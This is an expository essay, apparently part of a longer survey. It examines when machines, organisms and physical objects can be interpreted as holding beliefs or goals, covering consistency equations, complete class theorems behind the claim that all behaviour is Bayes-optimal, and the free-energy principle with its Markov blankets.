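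The later version, which rewarded a warm room and penalized fuel use, distinguishes the two devices, because the thermostat is optimal only for a limited range of fuel penalties and the backwards thermostat is never optimal. So the definition can support informative claims about a particular goal, but the claim that a machine solves some POMDP is true of every deterministic machine. The specification theorem reached the same result from behaviour alone, using a copy of the machine as the testing environment.

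### What bare consistency tests for

The self-copy needs a deterministic machine, and that is close to being the only thing consistency demands. To see this, suppose that the observer allows only interpretations in which no input is ever subjectively impossible. Four steps then settle which machines can have beliefs that vary:

1. Bayes' rule yields only one posterior, so all the states that can follow a state y after an input s must carry the same belief, as Biehl and Virgo also note.
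2. J and E depend on y only through the belief attached to it. If two states carry the same belief, the states that follow them after the same input must therefore carry the same belief as each other.
3. Merge all the states that step 1 forces to agree, then those that step 2 forces to agree, and continue until nothing more needs merging. Each merged state now has exactly one successor for each input, so the result is a deterministic machine.
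4. If only one merged state is left, the beliefs cannot vary. If there are several, give the observer's hidden world one state for each of them, let it evolve as the merged machine does, and let every original state stand for certainty about the merged state that contains it. Whatever move the original machine makes, it lands inside the merged state that the copy has moved to, so the check for the self-copy goes through unchanged.

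Beliefs that vary are therefore possible exactly when the merging leaves a deterministic machine with more than one state.

The worn-out thermostat merges into a single state, since its two states had to carry the same belief. A working thermostat with a small lamp that flickers at random has four states, one for each combination of stored reading and lamp. After a "cold" reading, the lamp may be on or off, so the two "cold" states merge, and so do the two "warm" ones. This leaves the ordinary thermostat, whose states can carry different beliefs. For the machine in the 2021 paper that draws balls from a bag, the result depends on what it does when given impossible inputs. If its random jumps on those inputs can land on any of its three states, all three merge.

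Determinism matters because the ideal filter in Virgo's account moves to a single new belief once the observation is known. Any randomness in the physical machine therefore must not affect which belief the interpretation map assigns. Biehl and Virgo observe that the map can meet this requirement by assigning the same belief to several internal states, which gives a coarse description of the machine.

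The same reasoning applies to goals. An optimal policy that assigns one action to each belief gives merged states the same output. If a machine's merged states do have the same output, the self-copy POMDP of the merged machine fits the original; otherwise, no POMDP in which every input remains possible does. The thermostat with the flickering lamp solves a POMDP when the lamp is hidden in its case, but not when the lamp counts as one of its outputs. So a Moore machine solves some POMDP in which every input remains possible exactly when its starting state and inputs together determine all its outputs. These are the systems with deterministic behaviour, which the specification theorem also identifies without reference to internal states.

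According to McGregor and colleagues, the 2021 paper showed that the conditions for a consistent interpretation are "relatively weak, at least in formal terms". The conditions are weak for deterministic machines, but not for machines with noise in every transition. A single device, such as the memory chip discussed earlier, can fall into either group depending on the level at which the observer describes it.

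### Finite machines cannot learn a fixed fact

The definition excludes much more when the observer insists that the hidden state never changes. In such a Bayesian inference interpretation, the equation reads

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = E(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

for every move the machine can make, where φ(s | h) is the probability of the input s under hypothesis h. Write it out for two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and divide one line by the other. E cancels, and taking logarithms gives

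log odds after s = log odds before s + log [φ(s | h₁) / φ(s | h₂)].

The last term does not depend on the machine's state, so a given input always adds the same amount to the log odds. For the coins that land on +1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, every +1 adds log 3, or about 1.10.

A machine with finitely many states can't store an endless series of such increases. Suppose it has 100 states and receives +1 a hundred times in a row. Counting the starting state, its history contains 101 states, so at least one appears twice. The log odds should have risen by at least 1.10 between the two visits, but each state corresponds to only one belief. The observer therefore can't interpret the machine as reasoning about these two coins unless its beliefs already rule out one of them.

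The general result is that a machine with finitely many states and inputs, for which no input is ever subjectively impossible, never changes its belief under any inference interpretation. The proof has to deal separately with hypotheses that give some input a probability of zero, since a single such input would eliminate them outright:

1. Take any state y, any two hypotheses that have positive probability there, and any input s that both of them allow. Repeating s never eliminates either hypothesis, and it eventually brings some state up twice. The amount that s adds to the log odds must then be zero, so the two hypotheses give s the same probability.
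2. Starting again from y, feed the machine every input once, one after another. No input is impossible, so the belief after each one is a proper probability distribution, and at least one hypothesis survives them all. Call it h∗. It gives every input a positive probability.
3. Compare h∗ with any other hypothesis h that has positive probability at y. By step 1 they agree on every input that h allows. The probabilities that h gives to those inputs add up to 1, so those that h∗ gives to them also add up to 1. That leaves nothing for any input that h excludes. But h∗ gives every input a positive probability, so h can't exclude any.
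4. All the hypotheses that are still in play at y therefore predict the inputs identically. No input favours one over another, and the belief stays as it was.

Two states can still carry different beliefs if the machine can never pass between them. The argument applies to each possible path separately, so it covers random machines as well as deterministic ones.

This explains a pattern in the examples in Virgo and colleagues' 2021 paper. Two of their three inference machines, the pair of counts and the difference counter, have infinitely many states and treat no input as impossible. The third has three states, and its beliefs change only because it rules out some inputs that might arrive. The counter capped at 1,000, which could not carry uncertain beliefs about two different coins, was one instance of the general rule.

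Every physical memory is finite, so no real device can learn a fixed fact in this exact sense while treating every input as possible. This restriction excludes many systems, but not the ones we would want to exclude. It rules out an ordinary digital counter with a very high maximum, which is a sensible device for working out which of two coins someone is tossing. The traffic light still qualifies, because its observer can choose a hidden world that changes at every step. Admitting the counter would require a definition that tolerates small errors, but that alone would not exclude the self-copy, whose errors are zero.

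### Universality and plurality

Two complaints about these definitions are easy to confuse. One is that every system satisfies them, or every deterministic system if the beliefs are required to vary. The other is that a system that satisfies them has many interpretations, and its dynamics give no reason to choose one over another.

Universality and plurality do not imply each other, and either alone would do little harm. Every physical object has a mass, but mass is still an informative notion because each object has a particular mass that a balance can measure. If only a few machines could be interpreted as estimating the bias of a coin, it would be useful to know that a given machine was one of them, even if the observer could choose among several pairs of coins. Ascriptions of beliefs have both problems. Nearly every system has some consistent interpretation, so learning that a system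 has one is not very informative, and the system's dynamics do not determine which interpretation is right.

McGregor and colleagues count plurality as a strength, but not universality, which they present as a counterintuitive result.

They also point out how much the possible interpretations can differ. The classical representation theorems of decision theory recover a person's utilities from their preferences, uniquely up to fairly simple transformations such as a change of scale. By contrast, teleo-environments that specify the same policy can be "of very different character". Interpretations of internal states differ just as widely. For example, the difference counter has two interpretations that no change of scale can turn into each other. Under one, it is permanently unsure which of two coins someone is tossing. Under the other, its self-copy, it is always certain about a world that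 changes with every input.

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent internal model, and these look like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's claim about regulators. In their 2025 good-regulator paper, Virgo and colleagues avoid the conflict by allowing the ascribed model to be trivial, so their theorem needs no extra assumptions to cover every agent that succeeds at regulation. The theorem is sound on those terms, but because it also covers agents whose ascribed beliefs never change, it can't support the stronger claim that regulation requires an agent to keep track of its surroundings.

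In that paper, several interpretations can remain even after the observer has settled on a goal. To apply the theorem, the observer must pick a set of joint states of agent and environment that lies within the goal and that the two never leave once they are in it. There are often several such sets, and the choice among them changes which beliefs the observer ascribes to the agent.

In 2021, Virgo and colleagues noted that the consistency equation can be used in two directions. An observer can fix the interpretation and look for machines that satisfy it, or fix the machine and look for interpretations that fit it. All the empty constructions fix the machine and then adjust the hidden world, the model and the reward until they fit. If an observer instead chooses the model and interpretation map before examining the machine, the interpretation can fail, as it did for the thermostat with its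 memory stuck on "cold".

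## Complete class theorems and the claim that all behaviour is optimal

The *complete class theorems*, an older group of results in statistics, allow much less adjustment than the empty constructions do. The statistician already knows how each possible state of the world produces data and how bad each mistake is, so only the prior probabilities of the states can be adjusted. Several neuroscientists have nevertheless cited these theorems to support the sweeping claim that any behaviour is optimal under some prior beliefs.

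### What Wald and Brown proved

A *decision rule* assigns an act to each possible observation, and a *loss function* measures how bad each act is in each state. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss over the data that the state would produce. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A rule is *Bayes* for a prior if no other rule has a lower average risk, weighting each state by its prior probability.

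*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) proves that, "under some weak conditions", for every decision rule that isn't Bayes for any prior, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state. If the non-Bayes rule is admissible, the Bayes rule can't have a lower risk in any state either, so the two have the same risk in every state.

With infinitely many states, some versions of the theorem must also include limits of Bayes rules. Suppose someone estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by reporting a single measurement. Under squared-error loss this rule is admissible, but no prior makes it Bayes. For a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 99, the Bayes estimate is 99% of the measurement. As the prior's variance grows, this fraction approaches 100% without reaching it.

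Brown's (1981) *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* covers problems with finitely many possible data sets. It describes a complete class by a stepwise procedure, with Bayes rules for a modified version of the problem at each step. Two tosses of a coin show why one step may not be enough. Suppose we estimate the probability of heads by the observed fraction, under squared-error loss. The estimate is 0 after no heads, 1/2 after one and 1 after two. An estimate of 0 is Bayes only if the posterior gives probability 1 to a coin that never lands heads, and an estimate of 1 only if it gives probability 1 to a coin that always does. The prior must therefore exclude every probability strictly between 0 and 1. But under such a prior, one head in two tosses is impossible, so any estimate after that result counts as Bayes, even 7, although an estimate of 1 would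 dominate it.

Subjectively impossible inputs left the same gap in the consistency equation. The stepwise method closes it by adding a second problem that contains only the data the first prior excluded and has its own prior. This second step allows an estimate of 1/2 but not 7. In *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, Skibinsky and Rukhin give the general form for any number of tosses, which they credit to Johnson (1971). Every admissible estimate is 0 up to some number of heads, 1 from some higher number on, and between those numbers a ratio of two averages over a prior.

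### The umbrella

Someone hears a rain signal each morning that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, and decides whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet costs 1, and so does carrying an umbrella on a dry day. There are four rules that don't involve chance:

| Rule | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 1 |
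| Never take the umbrella | 1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk in rain on one axis and its risk in dry weather on the other. A person can reach any point on the line between two rules by choosing between them at random. The reachable points therefore form a convex set, here a four-sided figure with the four rules at its corners.

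The proof of the theorem for finitely many states uses this picture. Take an admissible point. Any point that dominated it would lie below it, to its left, or both, and no attainable point does. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, so one can draw a line through the admissible point with every attainable point on or above it and every dominating point on or below it. Such a line can't slope upwards, because then some of the dominating points would lie on the wrong side. It therefore has the form

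w₁ × risk in rain + w₂ × risk in dry weather = a constant,

where neither weight is negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior. Every attainable rule has an average risk at least as high under this prior, so the admissible rule is Bayes. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

In the example, following the signal is Bayes-optimal whenever the prior probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above that range, it is best to always take the umbrella, and below it, to never take it. Doing the opposite of what the signal indicates has an average risk of 0.8 under every prior, compared with 0.2 for following the signal, so no prior makes it optimal.

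The theorem also excludes a less perverse habit, which psychologists call probability matching. After hearing "rain", a person who started from even odds should give rain a probability of 0.8. Some people in such situations take the umbrella 80% of the time instead of every time. If they also leave it behind 80% of the time after hearing "dry", their risk is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 in both states, and always following the signal dominates.

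To make the opposite rule optimal, the observer has to change something the theorem holds fixed. The observer could suppose that the person wants to be wrong, so that correct choices incur the losses, or that the person believes the signal is right only 20% of the time.

### Trading prior for loss

Even when the theorem supplies a prior, the prior is tied to the assumed losses. Write p for the probability of rain, W for the loss from getting wet and C for the loss from carrying an umbrella on a dry day. After the signal "rain", the person should take the umbrella if

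p × 0.8 × W > (1 − p) × 0.2 × C.

After "dry", the 0.8 and the 0.2 swap. The prior and the losses affect the choice only through the ratio of p × W to (1 − p) × C.

Suppose that one person gives rain a probability of 0.5 but minds getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Multiplying each probability by its cost gives 2 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather. Another person minds both equally but gives rain a probability of 0.8, so the products are 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 4 in both cases. If a forecast is correct 80% of the time, both people take the umbrella after "rain" and are indifferent after "dry", because the forecast's accuracy exactly offsets that ratio. They also behave alike at other accuracies. Both would follow a forecast that was correct 90% of the time, and both would always take the umbrella if it was correct 70% of the time.

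In general, the observer can multiply all the losses in one state by any positive number, divide that state's prior probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing any choice. To tell the two people apart, the observer needs a second task with different stakes, such as a bet on rain for a known sum. A later section covers such tests.

### Reading beliefs off preferences

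Economists and philosophers have a more direct way of getting from choices to beliefs. A *representation theorem* shows that if a person's preferences between options satisfy certain axioms, the person ranks the options as someone maximising expected utility would. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. McGregor and colleagues explain that the three best-known theorems differ in what the person ranks. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries with known probabilities, Leonard Savage used acts, and Ethan Bolker used propositions, meaning possible facts the person would like to be true.

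Savage's theorem recovers both utilities and unique probabilities, but only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state. If getting wet may matter more in some states than in others, a change in the prior can again be offset by a change in the loss.

McGregor and colleagues don't take preferences as given, because an observer can't infer either a person's preferences or their beliefs from behaviour without already knowing the other.

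The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a more basic objection in 2000. Some philosophers had argued that because a person with coherent preferences can be represented as having probabilities, that person's degrees of belief must obey the probability laws. Zynda replied that other representations fit the same preferences equally well. For example, the person's degree of belief could be 1 + 9p instead of p, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.8 would then believe in rain to degree 8.2 and in dry weather to degree 2.8, which don't add up to 1. The preferences stay the same if the theorist also replaces expected utility with a rule that subtracts 1 from each belief and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes.

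One could reply that this is the same belief in different units. That seems right about the example, but it means accepting Zynda's point that the preferences satisfy the axioms and the theorist chose to describe them with numbers that add up to 1. Anyone who holds that the person really has those probabilities needs a further reason, such as simplicity or predictive success.

### From admissible rules to any behaviour

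The broad claim appears mainly in work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators on active inference, a theory in which perception and action both make an organism's observations agree with its model of the world. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) carefully state the theorem that any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function, and the pair need not be unique.

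Later papers state the claim with fewer conditions. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, apply the theorems to any behaviour "which can be described by a loss function". Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, drop that condition and write that some prior belief always "renders an observed behavior Bayes optimal". *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* makes the same claim about all behaviour, including harmful behaviour.

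Complete class theorems don't show that all behaviour is optimal, because they concern only admissible rules and some behaviour is inadmissible. In the umbrella problem, neither doing the opposite of a reliable signal nor matching probabilities is Bayes for any prior. Finding a loss function that makes these behaviours optimal doesn't support the claim, because a loss function that assigns the same loss to everything makes every rule optimal, just as a constant reward did for POMDPs.

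A defender can restore the claim by enlarging the set of states. Suppose the observer adds the possibility that the signal is reversed, so that there are four states, rain or dry with a normal or reversed signal. Doing the opposite of what the signal indicates now has a risk of 0.2 in both reversed states, where following the signal has 0.8, so neither rule dominates the other. No other rule is dominated either. If all four states are equally probable, the signal carries no information about the weather and every rule has an average risk of 0.5, whereas a rule that dominated another would have a lower average.

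Admissibility therefore depends on which states the observer includes, and with a broad enough list the theorem applies to all behaviour. The result is weak, though, because a rule that only ties for best still counts as optimal. Doing the opposite of what the signal indicates is the single best rule under a prior that favours a reversed signal, but probability matching is at best tied with other rules under any prior.

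Parr and colleagues enlarge the states in this way when they classify neurological syndromes by their abnormal priors. Among these priors they list a "disrupted likelihood" for conduction aphasia (trouble repeating speech) and visual agnosia (failure to recognise objects). They treat damage to a brain connection as an abnormal prior belief about how causes produce sensations. This is legitimate, because a Bayesian may have prior beliefs about a likelihood, but in Wald's setting the statistician already knows the likelihood.

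Parr and colleagues conclude that one can treat even pathological behaviour as the result of processes that implement Bayesian inference. This goes beyond behaviour to what happens in the brain, but the theorem only compares rules by their risks, regardless of how anyone carries them out. Hansen's three-state controller acted optimally although its states could not carry consistent beliefs, and a person can follow the rain signal out of habit.

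*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) extends the claim to any neural network that minimises a cost function. This matches Wald's setting only loosely, because his loss depends on an unknown state of the world, whereas the network's cost depends on its observations and its own activity and connections. An observer has to introduce the hidden states before risks can be compared. The paper leaves the technical details of this step to a supplement and acknowledges that the theorem doesn't specify the form of the model.

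Most of the paper therefore develops a direct construction that doesn't need the theorem. It takes networks of a particular type, assumes that their activity and learning minimise the same cost, and identifies that cost with the one for Bayesian inference in a POMDP with binary states. The result is substantive because other networks may not satisfy the assumptions. *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (Isomura, 2024) follows the same strategy and adds a third equivalent, a differentiable version of the Turing machine.

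### Preferences written as priors

Active inference also changes what "prior" means. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple recipe for turning a reward R(o) for an observation o into a prior probability:

p(o) is proportional to e^R(o).

Suppose staying dry has a reward of 1 and getting wet has a reward of 0. The prior probability of staying dry is then e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. Doubling the reward for staying dry raises this to about 0.88, so a stronger desire in decision theory is represented here as a more confident expectation. An agent that acts so that its observations match this prior will take steps to stay dry.

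*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) uses "Bayes optimal" in this extended sense. Agents choose informative evidence, as in the design of experiments, and avoid losses, as in Bayesian decision theory, but loss here measures how far outcomes violate prior beliefs about them. Someone who wants to be wrong about the weather then has unusual priors, and doing the opposite of what the signal suggests is optimal under them. This makes it much easier to defend the claim that all behaviour is optimal under some prior beliefs, because "prior beliefs" now includes the losses as well as the probabilities of the states.

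Friston and colleagues suggest that this in one sense resolves the problem of the non-unique pair, because there is no longer a separate cost function. Both parts of the pair now share a name, but an observer who watches someone carry an umbrella still can't tell whether that person thinks rain is likely or has a strong "expectation" of staying dry. The two also behave differently, since evidence of a dry day should make the person think rain is less likely, but getting wet doesn't normally make people care less about being dry.

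Their construction shows that the recipe excludes very little. To reproduce an optimal policy, they set the prior probability of each change of state equal to its probability when the agent follows that policy. The agent then expects the changes of state that the policy would produce, and acts to bring them about. This step doesn't depend on the policy being optimal, so an observer could write the effects of a terrible policy into the prior in the same way, much as a system's own behaviour was written into its goal in the testing environment.

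Friston and colleagues consider priors more expressive than costs. A value function that assigns a number to each state can explain movement towards better states, but not movement that circles through the same states, as in walking or handwriting. A prior over movements can describe both. Rewards that depend on both states and actions can also describe both, as with the traffic light that cycles through its phases, so priors are more expressive only than costs that depend on states alone.

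They also answer the charge that priors are free parameters by arguing that learning and evolution optimise priors over longer periods. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) makes the same point mathematically: an agent can minimise free energy, the theory's central quantity, with respect to the prior as well as the posterior. If priors arise this way, an observer can't simply choose whichever prior makes a behaviour optimal. But then some behaviour may have no acceptable prior, and whether all behaviour is optimal becomes an empirical question that the complete class theorems don't answer.

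### Illness as a difference in priors

The claim has a practical purpose. Schwartenbeck and colleagues object to judging patients only by how far they depart from a single correct standard. Two patients may make the same mistakes for different reasons. Describing each patient as rational given their own model directs attention to those reasons.

They illustrate this with a game. Players start with an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and have four or eight trials in which to accept it or wait. After each wait the offer may vanish, rise to 80 pence or stay the same, and as the game goes on it becomes more likely to vanish and less likely to rise. In an earlier experiment with healthy volunteers, the researchers estimated how quickly each player expected offers to vanish or rise, how much differences in money mattered to the player, and the player's *precision*, which is roughly their confidence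 that a chosen plan will work. Players with higher precision waited longer.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues then simulated 256 games for each of several settings. Low precision made the simulated players accept early and erratically, and underestimating the danger of losing the offer made them wait too long. The researchers suggest that people with addictions may combine the two, which would make them impulsive and prone to risk. Players who overestimated the danger also accepted early, but less erratically, and the researchers connect this pattern with the anxiety in obsessive compulsive disorder. They leave tests on patients to future work.

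This is a sensible use of Bayesian models, but the complete class theorem contributes little to it. The model can fail to fit because it has only a few adjustable quantities and a fixed form. Without such restrictions, the trade between prior and loss comes back. Take a player with one wait left and an offer of x pence, and let q be the chance that the offer rises and r the chance that it vanishes. Waiting is better if

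q × (value of 80 pence − value of x pence) > r × value of x pence.

One player values money in proportion to its amount and thinks the offer is four times as likely to vanish as to rise. Another thinks it is only twice as likely to vanish, but values x pence at 2x / (80 + x), so each extra penny adds a little less value than the one before. Both wait if the offer is below 16 pence and accept if it is above. A clinician would call the first player pessimistic and the second less excited by large prizes, but their choices in this one-step game would not distinguish them at any initial offer.

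The theorem also blurs a distinction that these researchers want to keep. Schwartenbeck and colleagues separate two causes of poor behaviour, failures of inference and sound inference from a bad model, but add that one can always describe the first as the second. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review from the same research tradition, calls this difficulty an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". According to the review, any behaviour is optimal for some priors and utilities, yet some behaviour surely comes from broken inference, with drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. If both statements are true, finding a prior that fits a patient's choices can't show that the patient's inference is intact.

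Parr and colleagues use Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem to separate healthy from pathological behaviour. They argue that a brain whose priors diverge too far from its world will fail to regulate that world. The distinction then depends on comparing the priors with the actual environment. That is a reasonable basis for it, but Virgo and colleagues' version of the theorem doesn't provide the comparison, because it allows the model ascribed to a successful regulator to be trivial.

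### The dispute over just-so stories

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued against this style of explanation in general in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers often choose priors, likelihoods and losses after seeing the data, so a good fit is weak evidence for a Bayesian theory. They also argued that simpler, non-Bayesian rules often account for the same results.

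Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in the same journal that year that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed what Bayesian modellers do. They argued that the Bayesian approach is a framework within which researchers build and test particular models. Few of these researchers, they said, claim that people perform a task near-optimally or that the brain literally carries out Bayesian computations. Bowers and Davis answered that many researchers appear to make both claims. They also asked how much psychologists can learn about the mind from models that only explain why a behaviour would be a good solution to some problem.

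The active inference papers support Bowers and Davis on what researchers claim. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that Bayesian inference can model how agents actually behave, and Isomura and colleagues describe a network's internal activity as encoding Bayesian beliefs. But Griffiths and colleagues have the stronger argument about testing. If we fix the states, the signal's reliability and the losses in the umbrella problem in advance, we can find that a person's behaviour fits no prior. The complete class theorem identifies the cases in which this happens, although its users cite it to show that it can't.

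The exchange ended without agreement, and researchers still differ in practice. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (II)*, had assumed that people decide optimally and used that assumption to estimate their priors and losses from their choices. This method can't test the assumption, because the estimates depend on it. By contrast, *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, a 2014 experiment, measured participants against the task's own standard, found that they fell short and investigated why. All the models it compared form beliefs by Bayes' rule, but some then choose at random in proportion to those beliefs, and others add sensory noise, a poor estimate of the prior or occasional lapses of attention. Optimal choice is one of the hypotheses compared, so another can fit the data better.

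The unconditional claim has spread into clinical writing. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* makes it the starting point for treatment, with the therapist asking which prior beliefs would make sense of a client's harmful behaviour. That may be a good question in a consulting room, where the client can answer it. But the behaviour alone is usually consistent with several answers, some about what the client believes and others about what the client wants.

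## Beliefs in the free-energy principle

The free-energy principle, the wider theory behind active inference, connects a person's prior with something in their body. A complete class theorem can supply a prior that makes the person's behaviour optimal, but it doesn't make this connection. Proponents of the principle start from the physics of a thing and its surroundings and derive what the thing's internal states stand for, so the observer has much less to choose.

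### From a boundary to a belief

Karl Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the world into four groups of variables. *Internal states* belong to a thing, *external states* belong to its surroundings, and *sensory* and *active states* lie between them. External states can directly influence sensory states but not active or internal ones, and internal states can directly influence active states but not sensory or external ones. In vision, the activity of the retina is sensory, the position of the eyes is active, and the activity of the visual cortex is internal.

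The ascription of beliefs then takes four steps:

1. Assume that the thing and its surroundings together have a *stationary distribution*, meaning that the probability of finding them in any given configuration stays the same over time, although the configuration itself keeps changing.
2. Assume that the sensory and active states form a *Markov blanket*. Once these states are known, the internal state gives no further information about the external state, and vice versa.
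3. For each blanket state, find the average internal state and the average external state that go with it. If each average internal state goes with only one average external state, this pairing is a function, called the *synchronisation map*.
4. Read each internal state as the label of a bell curve over external states, centred on the external state that the map pairs with it.

The third step can fail because the map from average internal states to average external states doesn't always exist. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), Da Costa, Friston and colleagues prove that it exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. Suppose a device has two sensors but stores only the sum of their readings. If the surroundings affect the difference between the readings, the stored sum isn't enough to determine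 the average state of the surroundings. For linear systems with randomly chosen couplings, the map exists with probability 1 if there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables.

The *variational free energy* measures how well the ascribed belief fits. It is the *surprisal* of the blanket state, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, plus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the ascribed belief from the correct posterior given the blanket state. This divergence measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that the name comes from an analogy and that this is not the free energy of physics. The principle's central claim is that the internal states of a thing with a Markov blanket behave as if they were reducing variational free energy, and so as if they were performing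 approximate Bayesian inference.

### Does a stone qualify?

Da Costa and colleagues give a small example with one external, one blanket and one internal variable. If we reverse the sign of the blanket variable, it can serve as a crude model of a stone in the open air. The variables are the temperatures of the air, the stone's surface and its core, in degrees above their long-run averages. Apart from random disturbances, which affect all three equally, they change at these rates:

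- air: surface − 2 × air;
- surface: air + core − 2 × surface;
- core: surface − 2 × core.

The surface is a Markov blanket in the stationary distribution. When the surface is 2 degrees above its average, the air and the core temperatures each have a mean 1 degree above their own averages, with a variance of 0.5. The synchronisation map therefore pairs a core 1 degree above average with air 1 degree above average. A stone whose core is 1 degree warmer than usual "believes" that the air is about 1 degree warmer than usual, with a variance of 0.5.

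The gap between this belief and the correct posterior is (core − surface / 2)². Leaving aside the disturbances, the core's rate of change is exactly minus the slope of this expression, so ordinary heat flow moves the core towards lower free energy. In this sense the stone counts as a reasoner about the weather. The example is symmetrical, so the air also has beliefs about the stone's core. Proponents accept this consequence. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, write that a thing's environment is also an agent that models it.

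However, the stone's beliefs are inaccurate. The average gap between its belief and the correct posterior is 0.5. If an observer instead ascribed one constant belief to the stone, that the air is at its usual temperature with a variance of 0.5, the average gap would be only 0.25. The disturbances in the core are so large that estimating the air's temperature from the core's through the synchronisation map is less accurate than ignoring the core.

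A different difficulty arises when machinery in a building shakes the pivot of a pendulum. The pivot's present position is not a Markov blanket between the machinery and the pendulum, even though the machinery affects the pendulum only through the pivot. The pendulum's swing depends on the pivot's past movements, which generally carry information about the machinery that the pivot's present position doesn't. The pendulum therefore fails the second step.

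### Comparison with the consistency equation

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues look for the parts of their definition in the free-energy literature, considering the case without active states. The machine is the internal state responding to the sensory state, the model comes from the stationary distribution, and the interpretation map takes each internal state to the Gaussian distribution it parameterizes.

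| | Consistency equation | Free-energy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The observer chooses it, and it may be false | The stationary distribution fixes it |
| Interpretation map | The observer chooses it | The synchronisation map fixes the centre of each belief |
| Updating | Exact, in discrete time | Approximate, in continuous time |
| Real environment | No conditions | A stationary distribution and a Markov blanket |

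Because the model comes from the real dynamics, the observer can't choose it freely, as the empty interpretations required. The observer can't, for example, invent a hidden world that duplicates the machine. An observer can still ascribe beliefs about the temperature on Mars to the stone, but if that temperature is unrelated to the stone's surface, the synchronisation map pairs every core temperature with the same Martian average. The belief ascribed to the stone therefore never changes, unlike the one ascribed to the light switch.

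The drawback is that the model can't be wrong. If someone moves a stone to a different climate, it has no ascribed beliefs until it and its new surroundings settle into a stationary distribution. The same core temperature may then represent a different belief, although the stone hasn't changed.

Approximate inference also allows varying beliefs in systems where every transition is possible, which the consistency equation restricts to constant beliefs. The core is such a system if its temperatures are divided into a finite number of bands and time into steps, because the random disturbances can take it from any band to any other. The free-energy account still assigns it varying beliefs and counts the disturbances as error. Virgo and colleagues think a consistency equation for approximate inference, if one can be found, might make the account's assumptions clearer and perhaps remove the need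 for stationarity.

### A principle, not a hypothesis

Proponents answer the objection that stones shouldn't have beliefs by saying that the principle isn't a claim about what stones are like. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes it as almost tautological and compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action, from which physicists derive the equations of motion of particular systems. On this view, the principle is a general description of "things" defined in a certain way. Nobody can falsify it as mathematics, but experiments might still count against it insofar as its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena.

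Ramstead and colleagues go further and say that trying to falsify the principle is a category error, like trying to falsify calculus, and that only the specific models derived from it can be wrong. They describe the inference as "as if", since a physical system needn't calculate its trajectory to follow it. They also accept that anything coupled to another thing holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense", and suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". In a footnote they add that others defend the more literal claim that physical systems really perform inference.

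This answers the charge of making a false claim about stones, but the triviality problem remains. If a belief in this sense is only an estimate that comes with being coupled to something, then we learn little about an animal's brain from the fact that it has beliefs. We would have to learn about the brain from the particular model of it. Calculus is also useful for building such models, but no one takes it to show what planets believe.

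Some proponents also distinguish kinds of things. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) begins with particles whose dynamics one can read as an elementary form of inference. It then defines *strange particles* as those whose active states influence their internal states only through sensory states. The beliefs ascribed to such a particle therefore cover its own actions as well as the external world. This makes it look more like an agent, which has to infer its own actions and their consequences.

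The distinction excludes the stone, whose surface acts on the air and also directly on the core. But a household thermostat has the same wiring as a strange particle, because its heater doesn't act directly on its memory, which changes only when the sensor reading changes. The wiring alone therefore doesn't distinguish a thermostat from an animal, though the thermostat would still have to meet the theory's other conditions.

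### Where the argument breaks

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine the argument in Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* step by step. They find that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. One is that internal and external states don't act on each other directly. The other is that these states are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that satisfy each condition without the other.

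A thermometer too small to affect the air has no exact blanket, unlike the stone, which exchanges heat both ways. Let a, s and c be the temperatures of the air, the thermometer's surface and its core, and let them change at rates −a, a − s and s − c, with independent random disturbances of equal size. The air affects the core only through the surface, yet at a given surface temperature, the air and core temperatures have a correlation of about −0.04. A warm core is a sign that the surface was warm a little earlier. That partly explains why the surface is warm now, so the air is likely to be slightly cooler than if the core were cold.

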